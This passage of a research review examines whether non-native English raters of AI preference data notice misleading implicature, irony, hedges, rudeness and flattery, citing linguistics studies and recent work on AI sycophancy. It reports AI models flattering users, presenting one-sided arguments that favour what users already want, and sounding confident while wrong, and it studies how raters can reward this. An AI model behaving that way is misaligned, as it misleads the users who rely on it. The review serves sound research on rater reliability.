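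Both sentences are true but misleading. To see why the first misleads, a rater has to notice that the model had the full report and could have written "all". By the maxim of Quantity, "some" then implies that at least one room is dry, which is false. Based on the experiments on "some", non-native raters should draw this inference about as often as native raters if they have enough time.

Readers need more steps of reasoning to interpret the second sentence. The user wants to know the boiler's condition today, so a 2022 result is relevant only if it still holds. A reader will therefore infer that nothing has changed since and that the boiler is safe. No single word signals this, and the reader also has to know that a later inspection replaces an earlier one. The sentence is more like Susan's remark about her neighbours, the kind of item that Taguchi's students found harder.

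To see that the implied claim is false, a rater must infer that the answer means the boiler is safe and then check that claim against the report, which is a separate skill from understanding the sentence. A rater who reads the sentences literally will find them accurate and may give the answer full marks. A rater who draws the inference but doesn't check the report will be misled and may also give full marks. A careful rater could also mark the answer down just for leaving out the 2025 failure.

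To separate these cases, a developer could ask each rater "According to the answer, is the boiler safe now?" and "Does the report agree?" Having raters compare two answers could also help. If the other answer says that all five rooms are damp, the rater will see the stronger word, "all", without having to think of it.

### Irony and sarcasm

An ironic speaker means something close to the opposite of what they say. Ironic criticism uses positive words, as when someone says "Such a great dinner!" about a bad meal. Ironic praise uses negative words with a friendly meaning, as when someone says "Such a horrible dinner!" about a delicious one. Sarcasm usually means ironic criticism aimed at a person.

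*L2 pragmatic comprehension of aural sarcasm* (2022) tested which clues learners use. Fifty-one Korean learners at intermediate or advanced level heard remarks that varied in wording (positive or negative), situation (good or bad) and tone of voice (sincere or sarcastic). They were faster and more accurate when the tone matched the situation, for example when a speaker sounded sarcastic about something that had gone badly. They also did better with positive wording. Advanced learners were more accurate than intermediate ones but not necessarily faster, much as in Taguchi's experiment.

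Chełminiak (2025), in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions Lies at the Heart of Irony Processing*, describes a 2016 experiment by Peters and colleagues in which native English speakers used both tone of voice and context to recognise sarcasm, while native Arabic speakers used only context. Text has no tone of voice, so both groups would have to rely on context, which could narrow the gap between native and non-native readers. But a gap can remain. In a 2021 experiment by Ellis and colleagues, which Chełminiak also reviews, Chinese learners read ironic and literal stories and were slower and less accurate than native speakers.

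Non-native speakers have the most trouble with ironic praise. *The roles of language proficiency and study abroad* reports that 50 Japanese students of English were worse than native speakers at recognising irony, and did worst with ironic praise. Chełminiak describes an experiment in which Cantonese speakers were much slower to understand ironic praise than literal praise. Native speakers also find ironic praise harder than ironic criticism, probably because people use it less.

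A rater who takes irony literally would mistake ironic praise for an insult and ironic criticism for a compliment. For example, if a user writes that they ran 30 kilometres before breakfast and the model replies, "How lazy of you," the rater would mark a friendly joke as rude. This mistake is the more likely of the two, because learners understand ironic criticism more easily.

Raters may see sarcasm more often in users' messages than in models' answers. If a user writes "Great, it deleted my files again", a rater has to notice that a cheerful reply misses the point. This is closer to labelling sarcasm in ordinary text, a task researchers have given to Indian and American raters.

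Raters with good English scores may still miss irony. The advanced Korean learners were more accurate than the intermediate ones, but the Japanese students' proficiency was unrelated to how well they detected irony, and studying abroad gave them no advantage. The Cantonese speakers with better English answered faster, and those who spoke more English each day were more accurate.

Chełminiak argues that bilingual people may be better at irony. To understand an ironic remark, a listener has to work out what the speaker believes, and some studies have found that bilingual children develop this ability earlier. One reason Chełminiak suggests is that bilingual people practise suppressing one language while using the other, which may help them set aside their own point of view. Another is that they learn early that other people do not all know the same words.

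The studies of adults support this idea less. In two experiments, Polish speakers with very good English understood irony about equally well in both languages. In a third study, which Chełminiak co-wrote, participants judged scenes from the television series *House, M.D.* They were about as fast in English as in Polish when they read or watched the scenes, and faster in English when they only listened. The Polish recordings had a translator's voice over the original actors, which may have slowed participants down. These results don't show that Polish speakers would outperform native English speakers.

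A study of bilingual people in Montreal found that those who were better at reading other people's intentions, and who lived in areas with more languages, considered irony more appropriate. The study measured whether people accept irony, not whether they understand it, and someone can understand a sarcastic answer and still dislike it. Chełminiak calls the overall evidence inconclusive, but it does count against assuming that every non-native rater will miss sarcasm, especially raters with excellent English and no time limit.

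### Applying the results to AI raters

Most participants in these experiments were students, and many had only intermediate English. NVIDIA's raters for general requests were mostly in English-speaking countries, so Kavetska's figures for C1 and C2 speakers may describe them better than Bouton's figures for new arrivals. This is a guess, because NVIDIA did not publish the raters' English levels.

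The spoken tests probably make the gap look larger than it would be in text. Taguchi found that limits on short-term memory contributed to the learners' errors, and a rater working with text can reread a sentence instead of having to remember it.

Multiple-choice questions probably have the opposite effect and make people look better at noticing hints than they are. Some right answers are lucky guesses. If everyone in Bouton's study who missed a meaning picked one of the four options at random, the students understood about 50% of the items and the Americans about 81%. The question can also reveal that there is something to find. O'Connell points out that a listener who is asked "Why is the woman worried?" learns from the question that she is worried. O'Connell's learners did about as well overall when they typed their own answers, but they still had the question to guide them, which a rater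 comparing two long answers does not.

The formula from the houseplant example gives a rough idea of how these error rates would affect preference data. In that example, raters who noticed the flattery chose the flattering answer 27% of the time, and those who missed it chose it 62% of the time. If raters missed the cue as often as Bouton's participants missed indirect criticism, non-native speakers would choose the flattering answer about 43% of the time and native speakers 36%. With Kavetska's error rates, the two groups would be almost the same, at 41% for non-native speakers and between 39% and 41% for native speakers. The 27% and 62% are invented, so only the comparison is useful.

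Both calculations use averages, and both groups still prefer the candid answer, but a single difficult phrase could change that. About two-thirds of the Slavic and Romance language speakers missed the criticism in "well typed", which is just enough for a narrow majority of them to prefer the flattering answer. Among native speakers, 54% missed it, and most would still prefer the candid answer.

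## Experiments on hedges and expressions of certainty

An answer is calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how likely it is to be correct. If a model is right about two times in three when it writes "probably", a reader who takes the word to mean about a 65% chance will trust the model the right amount. Raters will reward that answer only if they notice "probably", take it to mean roughly 65%, and don't mind the caution. A reader can notice a hedge but misjudge its strength, or understand it and still find it evasive, so it matters whether an experiment measured noticing, interpretation or preference.

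### Noticing the hedge

In 1996 the linguist Graham Low suggested the lexical invisibility hypothesis, which says that readers tend to overlook words that adjust the strength of a claim, and overlook hedges more than boosters. *Tunisian Students' Perception and Awareness of Metadiscourse Stances* (Dallagi, 2021) reports that about half of Low's nine participants noticed "very" and "extremely", but they overlooked "seem" and "tend". *Learners' Awareness of Hedges and Boosters in Academic Discourse* (Đorđević, Vesić Pavlović and Pavlović, 2026) points out that these participants were native speakers of English. A non-native reader who misses a hedge may therefore be doing what many native readers do.

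The linguist Ken Hyland tested the idea on non-native readers in 2000. Fourteen Cantonese-speaking undergraduates read an 807-word passage about language learning, answered comprehension questions and explained their reasoning aloud. They took the hedges and boosters into account in only 50 of 210 possible cases (24%), and hardly ever noticed the hedges. Hyland then showed them 15 statements from the passage and asked whether the writer was "completely certain", "fairly sure" or "uncertain". They got about half right. They recognised "may" and "might" easily, but many did not know "speculate" or "hypothesize", so part of the problem was vocabulary.

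Dallagi repeated the experiment with a longer text and 12 third-year students in Tunisia. The students first answered comprehension questions, most of them true or false, and then judged how certain the writer was.

| Tunisian students | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the word while answering comprehension questions | 28% (30 of 108) | 51% (61 of 120) |
| Pointed out the word when asked how certain the writer was | 81% (58 of 72) | 89% (96 of 108) |
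| Pointed out the word and judged its strength as Dallagi expected | 56% (40 of 72) | 49% (53 of 108) |

The students noticed hedges much less often than boosters when looking for facts, but most of the gap disappeared when they were asked about certainty. They seem to have known most of the hedges but paid no attention to them. Dallagi blames their schooling, which trained them to skim a text for the detail that makes a statement true or false. A rater checking a long answer for factual errors may read similarly.

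Studying English did not help the students notice hedges and boosters. In the first task, the three engineering students noticed 36 and the three English students noticed 16. The expected answers are also debatable. Some of the more proficient students thought "research has repeatedly verified" made the writer sound less sure, because the writer was relying on other people's work.

Đorđević and colleagues gave a similar test to 91 agriculture students in Belgrade, most of them at A2 or B1 level. The students judged 15 separate sentences modelled on research articles. They were right about 73% of the sentences that expressed certainty, 53% of those that expressed probability and 31% of those that expressed possibility. Guessing among the three main answers would give 33%, so the students appear to have done no better than chance on possibility.

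However, the errors were mostly small. In one sentence about a possibility, 67% of the master's students and 55% of the bachelor's students chose "fairly sure" when the expected answer was "uncertain". They noticed some caution but underestimated it. Across the eleven hedged sentences, students called the writer "completely certain" only about 20% of the time on average. They did worst on a sentence with the word "potential", which more than half read as completely certain.

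Students with better English scored higher. The correlation between proficiency and score was 0.30 for judging certainty and 0.39 for naming the word that expressed it. Proficiency therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores for judging certainty. Đorđević and colleagues suggest that the students' first language may also have affected their scores, since Serbian academics hedge less in their writing than English-speaking ones do.

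None of these three studies of non-native readers included native readers for comparison, and they judged readers' answers against a linguist's list of hedges. Đorđević and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Lewin in which authors failed to recognise many of the hedges in their own papers. PhD students who read the same papers agreed with the linguists more often than the authors did.

Mifka-Profozic (2017), in *Processing epistemic modality in a second language*, tested only eight native English readers and 12 Croatian students of English at B2 to C1 level. Participants read short passages one word at a time, pressing the space bar to see the next word, while a computer recorded how long they took. Some sentences used the wrong verb, such as "She can be looking for a new career", where English needs "may".

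Native readers slowed down on the third word after the mistake, spending 718 milliseconds on it compared with 456 in the correct version. The Croatian students spent about the same time on it in both versions (501 and 522 milliseconds). Both groups slowed down when "may" wrongly replaced "can" in a sentence about ability, so the Croatian students were not simply reading carelessly.

Croatian uses one verb for both "can" and "may", and usually expresses possibility with an adverb meaning "perhaps". Mifka-Profozic concludes that the students had not fully acquired the use of "may" for possibility. But the experiment tested whether they noticed a wrong word, which is different from noticing a hedge. A student who accepts "She can be looking for a new career" may still understand that the writer is unsure.

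### Liking the hedge

Someone who notices a hedge may still think the text would be better without it. In *Hedging*, Alonso Alonso, Alonso Alonso and Torrado Mariñas (2012) gave 30 researchers at the University of Vigo in Spain two versions of a paragraph about a vocabulary test. In one version, there "seems to be" a good deal of overlap between two groups' scores, and in the other, there "is". The participants had upper-intermediate English and worked in fields such as biology, law and economics.

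Sixteen readers chose the hedged version as more academic, and 14 chose the plain one. Those who chose the plain version called it clearer, more direct, more conclusive or less uncertain. Alonso Alonso and colleagues argue that these readers were applying Spanish conventions. They say a hedge in Spanish academic writing suggests real doubt about the claim, while in English it is often a courtesy to other scholars. If so, these readers understood the words but judged them by the norms of their first language.

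The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because no native English speakers took part and nobody judged the paragraph in Spanish. People tend to prefer answers that sound certain, so British researchers might have split the same way. The question was also about academic style, and a person can find a text more academic but like it less.

In a second task, the 30 researchers underlined the words that made another passage sound academic. Between 7 and 14 of them underlined each hedge, most often "seemed to be" and least often "indicates". Alonso Alonso and colleagues take this as a failure to identify hedges, but it is weak evidence of that because the instructions never mentioned hedges. A reader could easily notice "might" and still think that a phrase like "productive vocabulary" sounds more academic.

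### Putting a number on it

Studies of what these expressions mean have been larger, and most of the differences they found are small. Milczarski, Borkowska and Białek (2025), in *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects*, asked 229 Polish speakers to convert 29 expressions into percentages, once in English and once in Polish. Participants used a slider that did not display the number, to keep them from rounding. Their estimates differed significantly between the languages for 13 expressions. Some were higher in English and others in Polish, and the average difference was two percentage points.

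In *Bilingual Decision Making*, Brooks (2015) compared native and non-native speakers directly. At the University of Arizona, 34 native speakers and 146 people taking English classes wrote down a number for each of ten expressions. The learners' first languages were mainly Portuguese, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese.

| Average estimate (%) | Polish speakers, in English | Same people, in Polish | Native speakers in Arizona | Non-native speakers in Arizona |
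|---|---|---|---|---|
| certain | 78.8 | 94.2 | not tested | not tested |
| very likely | 81.9 | 87.1 | not tested | not tested |
| expected | 76.9 | 67.8 | not tested | not tested |
| likely | 68.4 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 64.2 |
| probable | 63.0 | 63.7 | 62.1 | 59.7 |
| possible | 58.8 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| unlikely | not shown | not shown | 14.5 | 20.7 |

The largest gap between the Arizona groups was about six points, for "unlikely", while people within each group typically differed by around 20 points. In one faint pattern, non-native speakers gave higher numbers than native speakers for the four weakest expressions and lower numbers for the six strongest, so their answers covered a narrower range. That would happen if a few of them did not know a word and guessed near the middle.

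Brooks also put the expressions into sentences about jogging and checking Facebook, but the results are unusable because the tables contradict the discussion. In the tables, non-native speakers gave higher numbers for all ten expressions, but Brooks writes in the discussion that native speakers did so for nearly all of them. The statistical tests appear to cover only about 24 of the 180 participants, which may explain the contradiction.

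In the Polish study, the biggest difference was for "certain". The medians were closer than the averages, at 93% in English and 100% in Polish. A minority of very low answers must have pulled the English average down, perhaps because some people were thinking of phrases like "a certain chance". Milczarski and colleagues excluded the 12 people who rated their own English below 5 out of 10, so the results may not apply to weaker readers.

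Their second experiment tested whether such differences affect decisions. They offered 281 participants, mostly students, a choice between 15 zloty (about the price of a small latte) and a gamble with a larger prize. They described the chance of winning in words, such as "very likely", and set the prizes so that the two options had about the same average value. Participants took the gamble about half the time whether they read the offer in Polish or English, and differences between the numerical meanings of the Polish and English expressions had no significant effect on their choices.

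A study of accountants better separated the effect of reading in a foreign language from the effect of translation. International accounting standards tell companies what to report when an outcome is "probable" or "virtually certain", so accountants in different countries need to interpret these terms the same way. In *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, Doupnik and Richter asked American accountants to assign numerical probabilities to the English terms. German-speaking accountants did the same for either the English terms or their German translations.

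The Americans put "virtually certain" at 92%, and the German speakers put its German translation at the same figure. But German speakers who read the English phrase put it at only 86%. They shared the Americans' idea of near-certainty but read the English phrase as weaker. The German speakers' answers differed between English and German for only four pairs of terms, all at the very top or bottom of the scale.

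Most of the other disagreements with the Americans involved three expressions: "expected", "not probable" and "no longer probable". Doupnik and Richter attribute these disagreements to language and culture, because they appeared even when the Americans and the German speakers read the same English text. That comparison doesn't rule out English proficiency as a cause, since only the Americans were reading in their first language. *Foreign language effect in accounting uncertainty expressions* (2023) reports two further experiments in which reading in a foreign language changed how people interpreted such terms.

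These studies suggest that non-native readers understand everyday hedges such as "likely" and "probable" much as native readers do, but may read the strongest expressions as slightly weaker. The gap ranges from about one point for "very probable" in Arizona to fifteen for "certain" in Poland. If the gap is real, it is a bias that non-native readers share.

### Relying on an answer in one's own language

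Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how people respond to an AI model's expressions of certainty. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages (French, German and Japanese), who rated their proficiency at C1 or above. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the beginning of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

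The researchers separately measured how often models gave wrong answers while sounding certain. They tested models in five languages, including Mandarin, which they left out of the experiment with people because the models produced almost no weak expressions in it. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people relied on a confident answer | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
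| How often GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a confident wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two. It is a rough estimate because the people answered geography questions and the model answered multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects.

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues explain that hedging is so common in Japanese that readers discount it.

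The Japanese participants gave more weight to hedges in English than to hedges in Japanese. This suggests that Japanese raters will not simply carry their habit of ignoring hedges in Japanese over to English preference data. The result fits Geipel's suggestion that the norms of a person's first language come to mind less readily in a foreign one.

The comparison also doesn't test whether non-native raters misjudge English answers. The same people read both languages, so it shows how the conventions of Japanese differ from those of English. Testing for misjudgment would require comparing how native and non-native speakers read the same English text, but Rathi and colleagues had no group of native English speakers who read only English. Their English figure is an average over the same bilingual people, all of whom reported C1 English or better, so the results don't cover weaker readers either.

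### What this predicts for ratings

Suppose a user asks whether a museum opens on Mondays, and the evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that it does. One answer is "The museum is probably open on Mondays" and the other is "The museum is definitely open on Mondays." The first is better calibrated. Non-native raters might give it less credit than native raters do for any of three reasons, and a developer could distinguish these reasons by asking raters how sure each answer sounds.

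| If non-native raters... | Effect on their ratings | Effect of asking how sure each answer sounds |
|---|---|---|
| overlook hedges more often | "probably" earns little credit for caution | the gap with native raters shrinks |
| read strong expressions as weaker | "definitely" looks less reckless if the museum turns out to be closed | their estimates for "definitely" are lower |
| notice hedges but dislike them | "probably" loses marks even when doubt is justified | the gap remains |

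The larger studies of what hedges mean to readers do not refute the smaller studies of whether readers notice them, because a participant who has to put a number on "probably" cannot overlook it. But the larger studies suggest that if non-native raters undervalue calibrated answers, it is probably not because they think "likely" means 90%.

The evidence that non-native raters overlook hedges more often than native raters is weak. Low found that native speakers overlook them too, and Hyland, Dallagi and the Serbian team had no native speakers to compare their students with. The best evidence is the modest link between proficiency and scores in Belgrade, where most students had weaker English than a developer would want in a rater. A gap seems most likely with B1 or B2 raters, long answers and less common hedges such as "potential" or "speculate", and may be close to zero with C1 raters and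 a short answer that contains "probably".

Overlooked hedges could still greatly affect the model, whoever overlooks them. Suppose that raters who notice the hedge choose the calibrated answer 70% of the time, and that the others choose it half the time. If 28% notice it, as in Dallagi's first task, raters choose the calibrated answer in 56% of comparisons. If 81% notice it, as in the second task, they choose it in 66%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for calibration would roughly triple, from about 0.22 to 0.67. The 70% is invented and the 28% and 81% come from 12 students, but the calculation suggests that the wording of the raters' task could matter more than their first language.

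The houseplant example shows that overlooking a hedge can also favour the better answer. The candid answer called the subscriber figure "perhaps a little optimistic". A rater who skipped "perhaps a little" would read a firmer criticism than the writer wrote, and would be more likely to understand the warning than a rater who noticed the hedges and concluded that the problem was minor.

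## Experiments on politeness, offence and flattery

Writers hedge to be polite as well as to be accurate. The candid answer about the houseplant business calls the subscriber figure "perhaps a little optimistic" partly to spare the user's feelings, and a rater has to decide whether that is tactful or evasive. Raters make similar decisions about bluntness, insults and praise. Linguists have studied bluntness and insults for decades by asking learners of English how bad a remark is. Researchers started measuring how AI models flatter users much more recently.

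### Rude sentences and ungrammatical ones

Bardovi-Harlig and Dörnyei (1998), in *Do Language Learners Recognize Pragmatic Violations?*, showed participants a video of 20 short scenes from a student's day. In eight scenes the last line was grammatical but wrong for the situation, which linguists call a pragmatic error. In another eight it was appropriate but ungrammatical, and in four it had neither problem. Participants watched each scene twice and marked the last line as acceptable or not. They rated any problem they found on a six-point scale from "not bad at all" to "very bad".

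A later study of Japanese gives an example of a pragmatic error. A friend suggests seeing a film together, and the speaker replies, "No, I won't." The reply is grammatical but curt.

The main groups were 370 learners in Hungary and 173 learners who had been in the United States for about five months on average. Their teachers, 25 Hungarians and 28 native speakers working in the United States, also took part. Wyner and Cohen (2015), in *Second language pragmatic ability*, describe a further group of 112 teachers of English in Italy.

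The learners in Hungary noticed more grammatical errors than inappropriate lines and considered the errors more serious. Their teachers and the Italian group agreed. The learners in the United States and their native-speaking teachers thought the inappropriate lines were worse. On this point, then, non-native speakers who lived among native speakers judged like them, while those who had learned English in their own countries did not. Wyner and Cohen suggest that English tests in countries such as Hungary may be partly responsible, because they often reward correct forms more than successful communication.

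Takamiya reports in *Pragmatic and Grammatical Awareness in Learners of Japanese* that better English had different effects in Hungary and the United States. In Hungary, the more proficient learners rated both grammatical errors and inappropriate lines as more serious than the less proficient learners did, and they judged grammar most harshly. In the United States, the more proficient learners judged inappropriate lines most harshly and were more lenient about grammar than the less proficient ones. An English test score alone would not have shown which kind of error a learner considered more serious.

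The comparison has some weaknesses. The learners in Hungary all spoke Hungarian, while those in the United States had various first languages and had chosen to study abroad, or could afford to. The native speakers were all language teachers, who regularly hear learners' mistakes and may mind them less than other people.

### What the replications found

Niezgoda and Roever showed the same video in 2001 to 48 learners in Hawaii and 124 students in the Czech Republic. This time the learners at home noticed more of the inappropriate lines and rated both kinds of error as more serious. However, the Czech students were unusual. Bardovi-Harlig (2026), in *Replication in L2 pragmatics*, places them in the top 5% of English students in the country, and they were training to become teachers, while the learners in Hawaii had come to study English and enjoy the beaches.

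In both places, the less proficient learners noticed more inappropriate lines than ungrammatical ones, and the more proficient learners did the reverse. That conflicts with the 1998 results from the United States. One possible reason is that learners can recognize a rude reply before they know enough grammar to spot a wrong tense.

Schauer (2006), in *Pragmatic awareness in ESL and EFL contexts*, removed one of the confounds by testing only German learners, 16 at a British university and 17 in Germany, and comparing them with 20 native speakers. The students in Germany were training to be interpreters and translators, yet they noticed fewer of the inappropriate lines than the students in Britain. After nine months, the students in Britain noticed more inappropriate lines and more grammatical errors, and came close to the native speakers. They also rated inappropriate lines as more serious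 than before, while their ratings of grammatical errors did not change significantly. The groups were small, and people who study abroad may differ from those who stay at home.

Schauer also asked the learners why they had marked each line as wrong. Some had objected to something other than the actual error, so the learners had identified a smaller share of the errors than they had marked, although the difference between the two groups remained. A rater can likewise give a sycophantic answer a low score because of an unfamiliar phrase rather than the flattery. A developer could check for this by having raters write a short justification for each choice, as NVIDIA's raters did.

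In *Gaining Pragmatic Competence in English as a Second and a Foreign Language*, Xu (2009) found that proficiency mattered more than location. Among 120 international students in the United States and 60 students in China, the more advanced learners did better on both appropriateness and grammar wherever they lived. In a smaller study by Han, Chinese high-school and university students were about equally aware of inappropriate lines and differed mainly on grammar.

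Takamiya's own experiment separates noticing an error from minding it. Ninety learners of Japanese, some in the United States and some in Japan, judged written dialogues.

| | 49 learners in the United States | 41 learners in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate lines noticed | 63.0% | 73.5% |
| Ungrammatical lines noticed | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| Average seriousness of inappropriate lines (1 to 6) | 4.8 | 3.7 |
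| Average seriousness of ungrammatical lines (1 to 6) | 5.1 | 3.7 |

The learners in Japan noticed more errors than those in the United States but rated them as less serious. If the seriousness scores cover only errors that learners noticed, and an unnoticed error counts as 1, the average penalty for an inappropriate line was about 3.4 in the United States and 3.0 in Japan, so the group that missed more rudeness would have penalised it more overall. Takamiya had no common test of proficiency for the two groups, and the learners filled in the questionnaire outside class, where they could get help. The calculation is still a reason not to use average politeness scores to measure how much raters understand.

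Learners with the same first language in the same country also differ. In *Regulatory focus predicts individual differences in pragmatic versus grammatical awareness and sensitivity*, Zhang and Papi (2024) gave an audio version of the task to 121 Chinese students at an American university. Students who worried more about failures and obligations noticed more grammatical errors and thought they were more serious. Students more interested in growth and achievement thought inappropriate lines were more serious. Wyner and Cohen describe a Japanese experiment in which learners' awareness of polite phrasing was related to their motivation but not to their proficiency.

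A preference for correct grammar probably matters less for AI preference data than it did in these experiments, because current models seldom make grammatical errors. But failing to notice a curt or presumptuous phrase could still change which answer a rater chooses. Schauer's results suggest that this is more likely among raters who have never lived in an English-speaking country, while the Czech results suggest that highly trained raters can be an exception.

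### Insults and strong language

Judging how offensive a word is takes less knowledge of the situation than judging a reply to a friend. *Thirty shades of offensiveness*, by the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele, reports an online survey of 1,159 native and 1,165 non-native speakers of English. The survey covered 30 mildly to extremely negative words from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English.

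In *Cunt*, Dewaele (2018) analysed the answers about one of the most offensive words in English. Non-native speakers were less sure than native speakers of its exact meaning and underestimated how offensive it was.

They may have felt less when reading it, or they may have judged it by similar words in their first languages. On a Birkbeck research blog, Dewaele notes that French and Dutch have related but much weaker words, *con* and *kont*. French and Dutch speakers could have assumed the English word was similarly mild. In that case the error would affect only particular words and first languages, and a Korean-speaking rater would not share it. If the cause were weaker feeling, non-native speakers of every background would underrate strong words in general.

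AI answers are far more likely to contain "naive" or "careless" than an obscenity, and an error about one taboo word is poor evidence of how people judge these milder words. Someone unsure how strong a mild word is could overrate it just as easily as underrate it. A rater who took "naive" for a serious insult would mark down honest criticism, making a flattering answer look better by comparison.

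In *The pragmatics of swearing*, Jay and Janschewitz asked college students who were native and non-native English speakers how offensive and how likely swearing would be in various scenarios. Their ratings depended heavily on context, including the relationship between speaker and listener. A chatbot has no settled relationship with its user, so raters have to decide whether it is talking like a friend, a colleague or a shop assistant.

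### Emotional force in a foreign language

Dewaele's work on offensive words followed research in which multilingual people described their feelings about their languages. They typically said that languages they learned later felt "disembodied", and that emotion words in those languages had less force than their first-language equivalents. These are self-reports, and people may find it hard to compare the strength of two feelings.

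Physical measurements partly support the idea that emotional language has more force in a first language. In 2004 the psychologist Catherine Harris presented Spanish–English bilinguals with taboo words, insults, reprimands and endearments, and measured the tiny changes in sweating that accompany emotion. People who had learned their second language late reacted more strongly in their first. Those equally proficient in both languages showed no significant difference. But in another 2004 experiment, Ayçiçeği and Harris found that swear words stood out from neutral words more in the second language than in the first.

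So a rater's emotional response to English may be weaker, but probably not for everyone and not for every kind of word. Late learners are often less proficient, so it is hard to tell whether proficiency or the age at which they learned English is responsible. If it is proficiency, testing raters' English would also identify those who feel less when reading it, but if it is age, two raters with the same C1 certificate could still react differently.

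A weaker emotional reaction does not necessarily change a politeness score. A rater can recognize that "What a stupid plan" is rude, and score it that way, without feeling hurt. The effect should be larger when a developer asks which answer the rater likes better, because liking depends more on feeling. In the houseplant calculation, weaker feeling made raters harder to flatter.

Raters also often judge praise meant for someone else. If a response praises a user's houseplant business, a rater who doesn't own that business has little reason to enjoy the praise, whatever language it is in. Emotional force should matter more in projects where raters write their own requests and talk about their own lives.

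### Measuring sycophancy

Researchers have often measured sycophancy by checking whether a model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user. That method does not work when there is no single correct answer, as in a quarrel with a sibling, so Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire for such cases in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They started with 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour and kept eight, which fall into three groups, or facets. Participants read a conversation between a person, "A", and a chatbot, "B", and rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

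In the second study, 291 people each read one conversation about a personal or moral problem. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to agree with and flatter the user and another to challenge the user's view.

| Facet | What the statements cover | Flattering chatbot | Challenging chatbot | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | supporting A's view; not disagreeing or questioning assumptions | 4.46 | 2.70 | 2.17 |
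| Obsequiousness | excessive flattery; eagerness to please; seeking A's favour | 3.82 | 2.17 | 1.85 |
| Excitement | enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with A | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.46 |
| Whole scale | all eight statements | 4.09 | 2.70 | 2.32 |

The last column gives the difference in units of standard deviation, which measures how much scores typically vary within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 2.32 means a randomly chosen reader of the flattering chatbot would give a higher sycophancy score than a randomly chosen reader of the challenging one about 95% of the time. In a third study, with 295 new participants and different conversations, the difference was 1.57, or about 87% of the time.

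These large effects show that people can tell a flattering chatbot from a critical one. The experiment did not include a chatbot that was only slightly too kind, so it provides little evidence about harder cases. Three AI models also rated all 838 conversations, and their ratings of the two versions differed even more, by 4.47 to 5.09, which suggests that the cues were obvious in the text.

The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and earned £1.80 for about 10 to 12 minutes. The main article does not report their first languages or English levels, so we cannot tell from the results whether proficiency affected their scores. The contrast is so strong that even a considerable loss of sensitivity among weaker readers would be hard to see. If the difference were half as large for them, they would still score the flattering chatbot higher about 79% of the time.

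Anyone using the scale to compare native and non-native raters would also have to check the questionnaire itself. One statement, that the chatbot "prioritized getting in A's good graces", uses an idiom that many B2 readers may not know. A low score on it could mean that the rater missed the flattery or did not understand the statement. The final scale also has no statements about sincerity, because answers to those were statistically unstable in the first study. It therefore cannot test whether a rater recognises a compliment as insincere.

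Participants' other ratings suggest how missing flattery could affect a rater's preferences. Those who saw more obsequiousness trusted the chatbot less and thought its information was worse, while those who saw more excitement trusted it more and thought its information was better. The correlations were modest, between about 0.24 and 0.34 in absolute value, and do not prove that one perception caused the other. But enthusiasm is easy to recognise from exclamation marks and words like "love", while recognising obsequiousness requires judging that the praise goes too far. A rater could therefore notice the enthusiasm, which people tend to like, and miss the obsequiousness.

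Users do not always enjoy more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made economic decisions, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and others after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot was already agreeable and flattering, so the result may show that people dislike excessive flattery, and it does not contradict research in which people preferred a flattering chatbot to a disagreeable one.

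*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which praise from a computer made people feel better and rate the computer more highly, even when they recognised the praise as insincere or inaccurate.

### Blatant and subtle flattery

Du and colleagues distinguish flattery, which is open and exaggerated, from ingratiation, which can be as subtle as a well-judged compliment or a show of agreement. Proficiency should matter much more for recognising subtle ingratiation. A1 courses teach the words in "What a brilliant idea!", but a reader needs much better English to suspect ingratiation in "Investors may need a moment to catch up with your vision." That sentence presents likely rejection as a sign of the user's brilliance, without direct praise.

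A model can also flatter users through which arguments it includes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. Overall, it gave 63% more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. Every sentence in such an answer could be neutral and true. To notice the problem, a rater has to think of the missing arguments, which takes knowledge of the subject. If the answer is about a business plan, an accountant with B2 English might do this better than a native speaker who has never read one.

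| Form of flattery | Example in the houseplant case | What a rater needs to notice it | Likely effect of weaker English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open praise | "What a brilliant idea!" | basic vocabulary | small |
| Suggestive wording | "Investors may need a moment to catch up with your vision." | a sense of what the wording implies | large |
| One-sided content | several reasons to resign now and none to wait | knowledge of small businesses | small, if the text is easy to read |

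These are predictions, since neither the sycophancy scale nor the decision experiment compared people by proficiency. A study could test them by showing the same raters all three forms of flattery and asking whether the answer implies that the business will succeed. If non-native raters did worse than native raters by the same amount on all three forms, a failure to notice wording would be a poor explanation.

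Raters may also disagree about open praise for reasons unrelated to comprehension. Wyner and Cohen point out that telling a Japanese professor "you gave a good talk" may be inappropriate, because it implies that the speaker is entitled to judge. "I got a lot from your talk" is safer. A rater who follows that convention might dislike an AI model that compliments its users.

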